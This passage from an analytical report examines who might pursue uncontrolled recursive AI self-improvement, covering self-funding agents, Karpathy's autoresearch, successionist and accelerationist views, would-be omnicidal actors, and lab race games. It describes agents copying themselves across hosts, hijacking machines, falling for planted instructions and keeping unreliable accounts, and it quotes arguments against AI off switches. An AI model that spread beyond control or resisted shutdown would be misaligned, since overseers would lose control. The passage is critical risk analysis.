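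Wen responds that building autonomous agents in the open, where people can watch them develop, is safer than building them in secret. This has some force, since COAI Research could criticise the design only because Wen had published it. But publishing the code does not show people what the agents do. *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (TBPN Digest, 2026) summarises an interview in which Wen was vague about how any of the agents earned money, explaining that successful agents, like human traders, would not advertise their methods.

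The evidence on what became of the agents is patchy. Nancy (2026), in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course, is Automaton's Web4 experiment*, reported for the crypto news outlet PANews that more than 18,000 agents had registered within days, but registration shows only that somebody started the program. Wen said that thousands were running and that the server credits he bought, $1,000 at a time, ran out within minutes. He had reached the limit on his personal credit cards, so the agents' independence depended partly on his willingness to borrow. He expected most of them to fail and a few to do very well, like startups. Speculators briefly pushed the value of a related cryptocurrency token above $11 million before it fell sharply.

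Accounts of individual agents describe modest results. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post signed Tiphis, is presented as the work of an agent called Fortune Cat that had run on Conway's servers for more than 230 hours and paid for its own computing. It could have paid with money its creator put in its wallet, so this does not show that it broke even. *The Graveyard*, on a separate platform called build or die where agents must pay or stop, lists 66 stopped agents, each with a last message. One that had been looking for email addresses blamed its end on searching the wrong directory. Some are marked "user killed", meaning that the people who launched them could still switch them off.

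### A hundred experiments a night

The only clear test of Automaton's changes to itself was its bank balance. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, took a much tidier approach with a small free project called autoresearch. An agent tries to improve the code that trains a small language model on a single graphics processor while its owner sleeps.

The project has three main files. The agent may edit only the training code. The other two are fixed code for preparing the data and a page of plain instructions written by a person. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Andrej Karpathy AI’s Iterative Self-Improvement of Code* describes how the agent changes the training code, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and measures how well the model predicts text. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it discards the change and tries something else.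 It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or around 100 in a night. Because every run lasts five minutes, the agent can compare very different designs fairly, at least on the same machine.

The method finds real improvements. VibeCodeHQ reports that Karpathy left the agent working on a 12-layer model for about 48 hours. It found roughly 20 changes that helped, and their gains added up. All the changes also worked on a 24-layer model, so the agent had not merely exploited quirks of the smaller one. Still, both models were tiny by commercial standards, and Karpathy called the project "just a demonstration".

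People keep some control over these loops. Nobody approves individual changes, but a person writes the instructions and chooses the score, the agent edits only one short file, and the owner can read every change in the morning. The score is the weak point, because if it is a poor measure of what the owner wants, the agent has hundreds of chances to exploit the difference before anybody looks. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) tests the same kind of loop on matching text to recitations of the Quran, and notes that it will work on any task that can be scored quickly and automatically. The method is likely to spread because it is the easiest way to get engineering work from an unsupervised agent.

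By November 2026, an ordinary user did not even need Karpathy's files. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes how Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, asked a commercial AI system to train as large a language model from scratch as it could in the environment it had. His single prompt gave no real detail on how to proceed, but the AI produced a small working model. When he asked for a better one, it tried a range of changes and tested them, with some success.

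Conitzer was surprised by how easy this was, but he acknowledged that the product was far weaker than the AI that made it. Ordinary users get little compute, and the size of a training run matters a great deal. He also thought the trial mainly showed that AI can carry out the steps, and gave little evidence about whether it can have radically new ideas.

### What a small actor can improve

These projects improve very different things, and only some of the improvements could contribute to continuing self-improvement. An agent that edits its scaffold, as an automaton does and as the Darwin Gödel Machine did under supervision, gets more out of the same model. Automaton is also described as upgrading its own model, which means that it switches to a newer one when a company releases it. Most of the increase in its intelligence therefore comes from research at Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals,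 and would stop if that research stopped.

In autoresearch and in Conitzer's trial, a strong commercial model trains a small model that is much too weak to take over the research. After a hundred nights, the small model may be considerably better, but the agent doing the research will be no better than it was at the start. Recursive self-improvement requires an agent to train a model that can at least competently replace it, which for a strong agent means training something close to a frontier model.

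An individual's discoveries might still matter to people with more hardware. If a trick found on a small model also works on very large ones, its finder can publish it and a company can use it the next day. Karpathy's 20 changes are mild evidence that tricks can transfer, though only from one small model to another twice as deep. Conitzer raises the further possibility that an AI might find an improvement in methods large enough to let it train a model more powerful than itself. Nobody in these cases has come near that. If somebody did find such an improvement on a single graphics processor, a company with a large data centre would be far better placed to exploit it.

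For now, individuals can run an agent loop that nobody supervises closely, or they can really improve a model, but the agents that have been hardest to supervise have done the least to improve the underlying AI.

### Agents that pay their own way

Uncontrolled agents could become a serious problem even without much self-improvement. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents may soon be able to support themselves financially. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a lasting AI system that gets and spends the resources it needs, and acts online, without continuing human involvement. Such an agent would keep running even if its maker lost interest or died.

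They describe four levels on the way there. At the first, an agent uses tools but a person pays for it, and it stops running if the payments stop. At the second, it earns enough to cover its costs, so its expected revenue over any period must at least equal the combined cost of its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. It is still easy to stop, because a single host can shut it down. At the third, it copies itself from host to host, and survives if new copies appear faster than anyone can remove them. At the fourth, it also adapts its strategies, tools and code as conditions change.

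According to its published description, Automaton would reach all four levels. It depends on Conway's servers, which is the weakness Qu and colleagues describe at the second level, and there is little sign that many of its agents earned enough to reach even that level.

Even the fourth level falls short of full RSI. Qu and colleagues assume that the agent keeps the overall goal its developer gave it and changes only its methods. Such an agent could be extremely hard to stop but still need a company to sell it a better model before it could become more intelligent.

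The paper's March 2026 text lists several barriers, most of which come from outside the agent. Benchmarks suggest that agents can earn more than they cost on some tasks, but a benchmark tests one isolated job at a time, while a real business has to operate continuously across many services. Websites try to keep automated accounts out with identity checks, puzzles and bans. Strangers can trick the agent into sending them money by planting instructions in text it reads. An agent that rewrites its own strategy may also damage methods that used to work by chasing a brief opportunity.

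In the April text, Qu and colleagues put more weight on the agents' own limits. They note that small errors build up over long jobs, and cite the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects and compares the results with professionals' work. The best agents then succeeded on about 2.5% of the projects, but in November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Competence is therefore a much smaller obstacle than it was in the spring. Finding customers may be a larger obstacle, since anyone who wants work from a strong model can usually rent the model directly.

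*OpenLife*, a project in Japan, is the best-documented test of whether agents can support themselves on what they earn (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran six agents for about twelve weeks, starting each with $600. The underlying software included an instruction not to pursue self-preservation, replication or power. The researchers removed it and told the agents they were artificial life. None earned enough to keep going, and from 9 May the researchers gave each agent an allowance of $15 a day.

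On day 85 a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by one of the agents, sami. Masumori and colleagues call this the first income an agent had earned on its own, outside any task they had set. A post on the agent's blog, samiopenlife, titled *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, also reports earning $50 by building a bot for an early client. The post's spending total is 79 days at $30 a day, twice the allowance given in the paper, so the agent's accounts may not be reliable. On either set of figures, the agent earned back very little of what was spent.

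Masumori and colleagues found that the agents could solve problems they were given but were much worse at finding problems that would earn them enough to cover their costs. Phone checks and sign-up forms kept them out of many services. One agent accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. The agents were better at cooperating, and designed a scheme for moving an encrypted copy of an agent elsewhere once the others agreed that its host had failed. The researchers could halt any agent at any time and saw no attempts to escape containment. Most of the agents ran on commercial models from the first half of 2026, so agents running on current models might well earn more.

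### Why someone would let go

Qu and colleagues name profit as one motive for building such agents. They acknowledge that a developer who cannot control an agent may not be able to collect its earnings, but argue that an agent tied to no single platform is safer from account bans, which should raise its long-run returns. They also describe ways of sharing the money. In one, all the copies use a single wallet that the developer can empty, which gives the developer an effective off switch. In another, each copy keeps its own funds and pays the developer a share of the surplus, like a tax. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. The tax model is more worrying because it rewards a developer for building something that no longer needs permission to run.

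Other people would do it as an experiment. Qu and colleagues compare them with the creators of Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and the free-software project GNU, who began without a business plan, and note that an agent with its own wallet might be hard to trace to its maker. But those projects grew because many people chose to run and maintain them, whereas a lone agent has to pay for its own upkeep. Qu and colleagues also list ideology and malice as motives that legal penalties may not deter. Experimentation fits Wen better than the other motives do. He published his code under his own name and, at launch, had announced neither funding nor a corporate structure.

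Qu and colleagues argue that self-sovereign agents could matter even if they seem marginal, because early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) also seemed marginal and had lasting effects. Botnets also make the agents' poor earnings less reassuring. A botnet has no hosting bill because it runs on hijacked computers, and an agent that did the same would need far fewer customers to cover its costs. Automaton's first law forbids breaking into other people's systems, but anyone can copy the program and remove that law.

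## People who want AI to replace or destroy humanity

Sigil Wen gave his agents a law against harming people. Other people would not mind if AI took over the world from humanity, and a few might want it to kill everyone. They are the most obvious candidates for deliberately pursuing uncontrolled RSI, since they would either want loss of control or lose nothing they value from it.

### Arguments for a successor

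Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made an early case for machines replacing humanity in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He argued that human genes built brains, brains built culture and machines, and machines can change far faster than genes, so the genes have "finally outsmarted themselves". Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the passage, in which Moravec calls the machines that push humans aside "the children of our minds". He thought people should be glad of this, as parents are when their children do well. But he expected the machines to outcompete people, whereas parents normally expect to share the world with their children.

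In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who worked on artificial brains, named the two sides of a conflict he predicted. Cosmists want to build godlike machines, which he called artilects, and see this as humanity's highest purpose, even though they accept that the artilects might exterminate people as pests. Terrans want to stop them. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists but also raised the main objection to their plan. He expected the Terrans to attack first, while they could still win, and the war to kill billions. Unlike Moravec, who described a change he thought was coming anyway, a Cosmist would knowingly build something that he might not survive.

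The best-known successionist today is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025. He set out his argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
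3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or people enhanced by AI, will inevitably take over. He welcomes this for separate reasons. He argues that living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, but people can understand and change a mind they have designed. Such minds could then design others, so he sees RSI as the next great stage of the universe after stars, planets and life. He also thinks the world is in a fairly bad state, so he has less to fear from change than someone who likes it as it is.

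Patel accepted all four steps but disputed Sutton's optimism about the outcome. He said that calling AIs our offspring is little reason to welcome them, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would happily hand power to a generation of them. He also argued that someone unhappy with the tsar in 1900s Russia should still have asked what kind of revolution would follow. He suggested treating AI as good parents treat their children, giving it sound values without planning its life. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, though he agreed that change should be voluntary. That condition is hard to reconcile with his conclusion, since people who did not want a successor could hardly opt out of one more powerful than they are.

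Sutton also objects to controlling AI. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which excerpts the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that he asked whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did wrong. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. So he rejects the off switch on principle, and that is the last form of control most developers would give up. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he told the magazine that human consciousness could go on "without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, replied in the same article that people with such aims were playing dice with humanity's future, and that this should be a crime.

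Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who runs invitation-only symposiums on the subject, sets a higher standard for the AI that would replace humanity. His "worthy successor" is an AI so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide "the future path of life itself", according to a June 2025 news report reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he argued in New York in September 2025 that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is only the torch that currently carries the flame. If AI could carry it further and feel kinds of bliss that people cannot, he argued, refusing to pass it on would be selfish.

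Sigal Samuel, who wrote the *Vox* article, answers that value is always value to someone, that there is no cosmic vantage point from which to rank species, and that humans are valuable to humans. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* grants Faggella's premise but imagines an AI that kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips without being conscious, making art or caring about philosophy, so that the flame goes out. Faggella's own test therefore counts against an uncontrolled process, because nobody can show that a system is worthy if nobody understands it.

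Some utilitarians reach a similar conclusion. Total utilitarianism holds that the best action produces the most total wellbeing, no matter whose it is. On this view, if AIs could be conscious, far happier than people and far more numerous, most resources should go to them. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss a compromise in which such AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans keep the rest. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) attacks their paper, based on the common belief that it is acceptable for people to care more about those they are connected to, as parents do. The utilitarian argument also depends on AIs having experiences, which nobody has established.

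### Accelerationism

Accelerationists care more about speed than about what kind of AI succeeds humanity. Nick Land, a British philosopher, developed the original version of accelerationism in the 1990s. He saw capitalism as a process that would end in artificial superintelligence and human extinction, and thought human values gave no grounds for objecting. Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) critically summarizes this view, based on an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê.

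The version popular in Silicon Valley, effective accelerationism or e/acc, dates from 2022. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, believes that the universe tends towards ever more intelligent systems and that people should help it along by developing advanced AI as fast as possible. He has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Even if the universe has this tendency, that would not make the results good, and if the results were inevitable, people would not need to help bring them about.

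Verdon's movement has wealthy supporters. *Vox* reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and that Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, invested in Verdon's company. Not all supporters are successionists. Many people use the e/acc label to mean support for faster technology and lighter regulation, and would be appalled by the idea of human extinction.

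Elon Musk is the only person discussed in this section who runs a frontier lab, but his views are less clear. In 2015 he argued against Google co-founder Larry Page, who thought digital minds should be allowed to take over and accused him of "speciesism" for disagreeing. In October 2026 Musk posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace people. Musk did not quite write that, and the metaphor does not require it, since a bootloader need not be deleted after it hands over.

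### How common the view is

Nobody seems to have asked a large sample of AI researchers whether they would welcome replacement by AI. The figures in circulation are guesses by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, reported in *Suicidal Compassion*. He estimates that about 5% of AI professionals think AI will be fitter for survival than humans, "so we should embrace that and just go extinct". He estimates that about another 10% accept extinction because they think AI will be "morally superior to humans" and the universe will be better off without us. Critch is well connected, but the people who talk to him about extinction may not be typical of the profession.

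The closest survey evidence on how many people want AI to replace humanity comes from questions about speed and safety. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey of AI researchers in which 29% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible and about four in ten did not. Researchers could want speed for other reasons, such as curing cancer, so 29% is at most a very loose upper bound on the share who want humanity replaced. Among the American public, a poll from the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that a majority thought expert-level AI should never be developed, or only after developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe. Just under one in ten were "bought in". The institute campaigns for caution, which may have influenced the results, but the gap between the two groups is wide.

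Questions about extinction itself can also give misleading results. Oxford researchers asked 183 Americans about human extinction, and almost 80% thought it would be bad, according to The Psychologist. The rest would not necessarily help to cause it, since some may have been unsure or found the question too abstract to have a view.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit proposes an explanation for why the view that AI should replace humanity keeps appearing among people who build AI. They want to be on the right side of history, but their work may be catastrophic. Most resolve this tension by telling themselves that the risk is low or that it is better for responsible people to get there first. A few decide that replacement would be fine, drawing on older ideas about human wickedness and cosmic evolution. Kulveit's explanation doesn't settle whether they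 are right, but if it is correct, their numbers should grow as the danger becomes harder to deny.

### Approving of a successor and building one

People with these views rarely try to carry them out. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York symposium, according to *Vox*. A researcher from one of the major AI companies said cheerfully that human survival was unnecessary, since AIs trained on human text would carry on the human spirit. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with people, and thought someone should then "take it off the leash". Nobody in the article described working on such a project.

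Resignation to AI takeover is probably more common than enthusiasm for it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a big AI lab who expected a benevolent AI to rule over people permanently. He said this was not his preferred outcome but was better than everyone dying, and that nobody could now stop superintelligence. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo had found this way of thinking to be common. Someone who thinks this way would be unlikely to release an AI on purpose, but might see little point in fighting to keep a safeguard.

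Émile Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of Silicon Valley, thinks the word "successionist" hides a larger group. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres separates people who want AIs to displace humans from people who want to become digital beings themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres argues that both plans end with ordinary humans dying out, because powerful posthumans would have no reason to keep them. That may be right, but the two groups want opposite things from AI development, because anyone who hopes to merge with a superintelligence has a strong selfish reason to keep it under control.

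In one attempt to organise, the engineer Anthony Levandowski set up a religion in 2015 called Way of the Future, devoted to an AI godhead. It achieved very little, and he had closed it by 2021. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats successionism mainly as an idea that could spread until people willingly let AIs set humanity's goals, rather than as a plot. Such a change would happen in public and need a great many converts, and the polling suggests it has hardly begun.

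### The apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagined a world where anyone could make a nuclear weapon by baking sand in a microwave oven. He thought civilisation would probably not survive there, because people differ so much in character and circumstances that a few will choose any given act, however cruel or self-defeating. He called those who would destroy civilisation, even if doing so greatly harmed them, the "apocalyptic residual". The term covers states as well as individuals, and their motives include hatred, revenge, delusion and failed blackmail.

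People who want to destroy humanity can matter even if they are a tiny share of the population. One person in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. Bostrom argues that everyone else has been safe so far because mass destruction has been hard. Nobody has a careful estimate of the real share, and it surely depends on the act, since far more people fantasize about the end of the world than would spend years trying to cause it.

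Since 2016, Torres has published papers on who might want to destroy humanity. Apocalyptic terrorists believe that a divine plan requires the world to end and that they have a part in it. Radical environmentalists think the biosphere would be better off without people. Some moral extremists might conclude that painless extinction is the kindest outcome, including strict negative utilitarians, who think only reducing suffering matters. Torres calls the rest idiosyncratic. They have private grievances and want everyone to die with them, a wish some school shooters have written about in their diaries.

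*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) also describes people who would kill humanity to make way for AI. In its fictional scenario, people compete to stage the worst atrocities in realistic simulated worlds, until wanting human extinction becomes a half-serious talking point and then, for some, a serious one. The scenario is meant to illustrate a possibility, and the paper does not estimate how likely it is. The real group it mentions, the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, only asks people to stop having children.

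Aum Shinrikyo came closer than anyone else to having both the wish and the means to destroy humanity. The Japanese sect, led by Shoko Asahara, expected an apocalyptic war and tried to arm itself for it. It had thousands of members in Japan and many more in Russia, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and university-trained chemists and biologists. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo but harmed nobody, because it had grown a strain used in vaccines. Its attempts with botulinum toxin also failed. In March 1995 members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway by piercing plastic bags with umbrella tips, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

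Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned Aum members for a 2011 study published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They found that the group had money and published recipes but lacked the practical skill that comes from experience. Asahara also chose people he trusted over competent ones because he wanted to test his followers' loyalty. An AI agent that knows the practical tricks would remove part of this handicap, so Aum is a less reassuring precedent than it was in 2011.

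On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old with none of Aum's resources, blew up a car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The clinic's stored embryos survived. He believed that nobody should be born without having consented to it, and that life was not worth having. Federal prosecutors said that a man he had met through these ideas had sent him large amounts of ammonium nitrate, and that Bartkus had asked an AI chat program about explosives. His philosophy was openly anti-human, but with one helper, a modest budget and an AI to consult, he chose a car bomb and a local target.

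Neither Aum nor Bartkus could have run a serious AI research programme. Aum had enough members and money but lacked the competence, and Bartkus had little besides conviction. These are only two cases, though, so they are weak evidence.

### One person with a recipe

Bengio thinks such history may stop being a guide. His 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. He argues that brains are biological machines, so researchers will in time learn the principles behind human-level learning. Computers running on those principles would surpass people, because they can copy themselves, share what each copy learns and read far faster. Somebody could then build a superintelligent system whose goals do not include human wellbeing. If the method is also public and the hardware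 affordable, a single genocidal person could build one.

Bengio points out that anger, hatred, sociopathy and psychosis already drive some people to violence, but the damage is limited because these states are fairly rare and individuals lack the means to do more. A public recipe for uncontrolled self-improving AI would give them the means. A nuclear bomb, by contrast, takes huge capital and expertise and destroys one city or region. Bengio adds that someone who wanted to destroy humanity might not need to write any code. Users had persuaded ChatGPT to ignore its restrictions within months of its release, and anyone can give an open model new instructions. ChaosGPT's owner had done roughly that a month before the essay appeared, but the model was too weak for it to matter.

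The argument holds if its conditions are met, but it is doubtful that they would be. No public recipe for superintelligence exists, and the first to have one will almost certainly be companies or governments with far more computing power than any individual. By the time a lone builder could follow, others would have had comparable or stronger systems for some time, and could use them to find and fight his. This is less reassuring where attack is easier than defence, as with a new virus, which spreads however clever the defenders are.

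It is also unclear why this person would choose self-improving AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that people can do severe harm by misusing systems with little autonomy. Somebody who wants to kill a great many people could ask an AI for help with a pathogen or an attack on infrastructure, which would be faster and leave fewer steps to go wrong. Building self-improving AI may take years and produces a machine with unknown goals, so it poorly suits someone acting out of rage.

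Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people live in many places and adapt, so anyone arguing that a catastrophe would cause extinction has to explain why rescue, survival and recovery would all fail. A bomb or an epidemic leaves survivors, but a rogue superintelligence could keep looking for them. Someone who wants to kill everyone and plans consistently therefore has a reason to prefer the superintelligence.

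Most of Torres's types would still hesitate to build an uncontrolled AI. A radical environmentalist would be risking the forests along with the people, because an AI seeking energy and materials could destroy both. A negative utilitarian would have to worry that the AI might fill the galaxy with new minds that suffer. An apocalyptic believer expects God to end the world and may not want an AI to do it. That leaves people with a grudge against everything, who are the least likely to have the patience to build one. None of these people could be sure that an AI they didn't control would kill everyone.

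Successionists have a much better reason to want RSI. They want to leave behind something that can look after itself and keep developing once people are gone, so a virus would defeat their purpose. Some of them also work at AI companies, unlike Aum's members or Bartkus. *Suicidal Compassion* calls utilitarians in the industry a severe insider threat. It imagines the public voting to keep humans in charge, and employees who think this a moral disaster releasing AIs able to overrule the public. Its evidence is weak, consisting largely of friendships, marriages and shared houses that link AI executives to effective altruism, a movement for doing good by calculation. The essay concedes that possibly none of the people it names favour extinction.

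An employee acting alone would struggle to run uncontrolled self-improving AI for long on computers that many colleagues use and monitor. They could more realistically influence ordinary decisions. For example, a manager who privately thinks it would be no loss if AI replaced humanity can approve a training run that a more worried colleague would have delayed, without having to explain why. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, says in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* that believers are few but "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence".

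Companies have some reason to watch for such people, if only to avoid embarrassment. Michael Druggan, who worked at xAI, announced that he had lost his job there after posting accelerationist opinions on X. Others with the same opinions have presumably learned not to share them.

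## Why rivalry pushes companies and governments to go ahead

Most people in a position to start full RSI do not want AI to replace humanity, and many say they are afraid of losing control. They may start it anyway because they expect a rival to. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quotes a post about this problem by Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in 2026. He wrote that many safety researchers he knows feel their companies are trapped in a race, because if a company stops, less conscientious people take its place, and if it continues, its staff may take part in enormous harm.

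Whether this is a good reason to continue depends on how large the harm is, and on whether a second project adds to it.

### Conitzer's game

Conitzer describes the simplest version of this choice as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. Each decides whether to start RSI. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to the player who starts and nothing to the other, but it also causes an expected harm, r, to each player.

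He first assumes that the harms add up, so two projects do twice the expected damage of one. Each cell below lists A's result first, then B's.

| | B starts | B holds off |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| A holds off | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

If B starts, A gets 1 − 2r by starting too and −r by holding off. If B holds off, A gets 1 − r by starting and 0 by holding off. Either way, starting is better for A by exactly 1 − r. So when r is below 1, A should start whatever B does, and B should reason the same way. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. But when both start, each ends up with 1 − 2r, which is worse than nothing once r is above 1/2. For any r between 1/2 and 1, both players start and both wish that neither had. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Conitzer illustrates it with r = 3/4:

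| | B starts | B holds off |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 |
| A holds off | −3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

At r = 1/4, both players start and each gains 1/2, so neither regrets it. At r = 3/2, a player who starts alone loses 1/2, and starting makes no sense regardless of what the other does. Conitzer thinks most people who worry about RSI would put r far above 3/2.

These cases call for different policies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to hold off is worth little, because each player gains 1/4 by breaking it. An agreement would need a penalty larger than 1/4 and a way to detect cheating. When r is above 1, the players only need to understand the danger correctly. When r is below 1/2, they would resent any restriction, but the game leaves out everyone else, who would suffer the harm without the direct benefit. A government could therefore reasonably forbid RSI that both companies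 wanted.

### When a second project adds no harm

The harms may not add up. Perhaps RSI always ends in disaster, or never does, and nobody knows which. One project would then be as dangerous as two. Conitzer's second game makes this extreme assumption:

| | B starts | B holds off |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − r, 1 − r | 1 − r, −r |
| A holds off | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

At r = 3/2 it becomes:

| | B starts | B holds off |
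|---|---|---|
| A starts | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| A holds off | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

A's best choice depends on what B does. If B holds off, A should too. If B starts, A suffers the whole harm anyway and may as well start too and take the benefit. The game therefore has two equilibria, or outcomes that neither player can improve on alone. Either both hold off or both start, and both would be better off if neither started.

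Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a duplex that may be made of extremely flammable materials. Both like candles. If the building is flammable and either neighbour lights one, both homes burn. Someone living there alone would never take the chance, but someone whose neighbour is already lighting candles gains nothing by sitting in the dark. He thinks people might drift into this situation. The neighbours get used to lighting tiny candles, and one day the shops sell only enormous ones. In the same way, AI companies are so used to everyone pushing ahead that they expect everyone to push ahead with RSI too.

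This version is more hopeful because neither player gains by cheating. If A believes that B will hold off, A wants to hold off too. The players need reassurance more than punishment, and the most useful thing each can do is let the other see that it has not started.

Conitzer expects the truth to lie somewhere between his two games. If a second project adds half as much harm as the first, the same arithmetic gives a Prisoner's Dilemma only for r between 2/3 and 1, and two equilibria for r between 1 and 2. If it adds none, there is no Prisoner's Dilemma at any level of r. People who defend racing often say that the other side will do it anyway, so the risk exists regardless. That argument assumes the second game, in which trusting each other would be enough for both players to hold back.

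The players may also disagree about r. A player who estimates it at 1/4 will start in either game. A more cautious rival, who estimates it at 3/2 and thinks a second project would add no further harm, will then start too, because losing 1/2 is better than losing 3/2. One optimist can thus draw a pessimist into a project that the pessimist expects to do more harm than good. If that harm is loss of control, the pessimist is deliberately pursuing uncontrolled RSI, as an accepted risk.

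Such disagreement is likely. At an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, Conitzer's working group had to list the conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. One member could not imagine any reasonable list and dropped out. The others listed many conditions, from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that they were imagining different futures. Some pictured today's AI, but much better at hacking and mathematics. Others pictured AI that runs robot factories but still thinks in ways people can follow, or AI whose thinking people could no more understand than a dog could understand a move to Japan. Nobody can choose a sensible value for r without deciding which of these futures to expect.

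### More rivals, less safety

Conitzer's players can only start or hold off. In practice a company can also choose how much care to take, and it usually has several competitors. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models such a race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Enmity measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. At 0 they do not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's safe success is as bad for them as a disaster.

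If the teams can see how capable the others are, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it took more care, the second team would do better to cut its own precautions and overtake. The typical lead shrinks as more teams join. With enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the winner's average safety level is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five.

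Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger in their model grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, so openness may not always help. A company that publishes how fast its models are improving also helps its rivals judge how much care to drop. The model assumes that one team wins everything and that the teams cannot make a deal, and either assumption may be wrong.

### Could a lab simply stop?

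Some people at the FAR.AI event rejected the Prisoner's Dilemma as a description of the labs' position. Conitzer names the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving as one of them. The bluntest objection is that nothing prevents a lab from stopping. The dilemma exists only if r is below 1, and the people running the labs sometimes talk as if it were much higher. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

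Anyone who believes this and continues must think the benefits are enormous, or that stopping would hardly reduce the danger. Amodei makes both arguments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first and the benefits are great. He also thinks AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

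In September OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time to concentrate on safety and security. It said this came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), but it still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A leading company can therefore withstand a pause of weeks, which weakens the claim that nobody can slow down alone. Nobody has tried a year-long pause, which would be long enough to lose customers and staff to a rival.

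### What governments want

Political leaders talk about the race much as the companies do. In September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. At the end of that month, President Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

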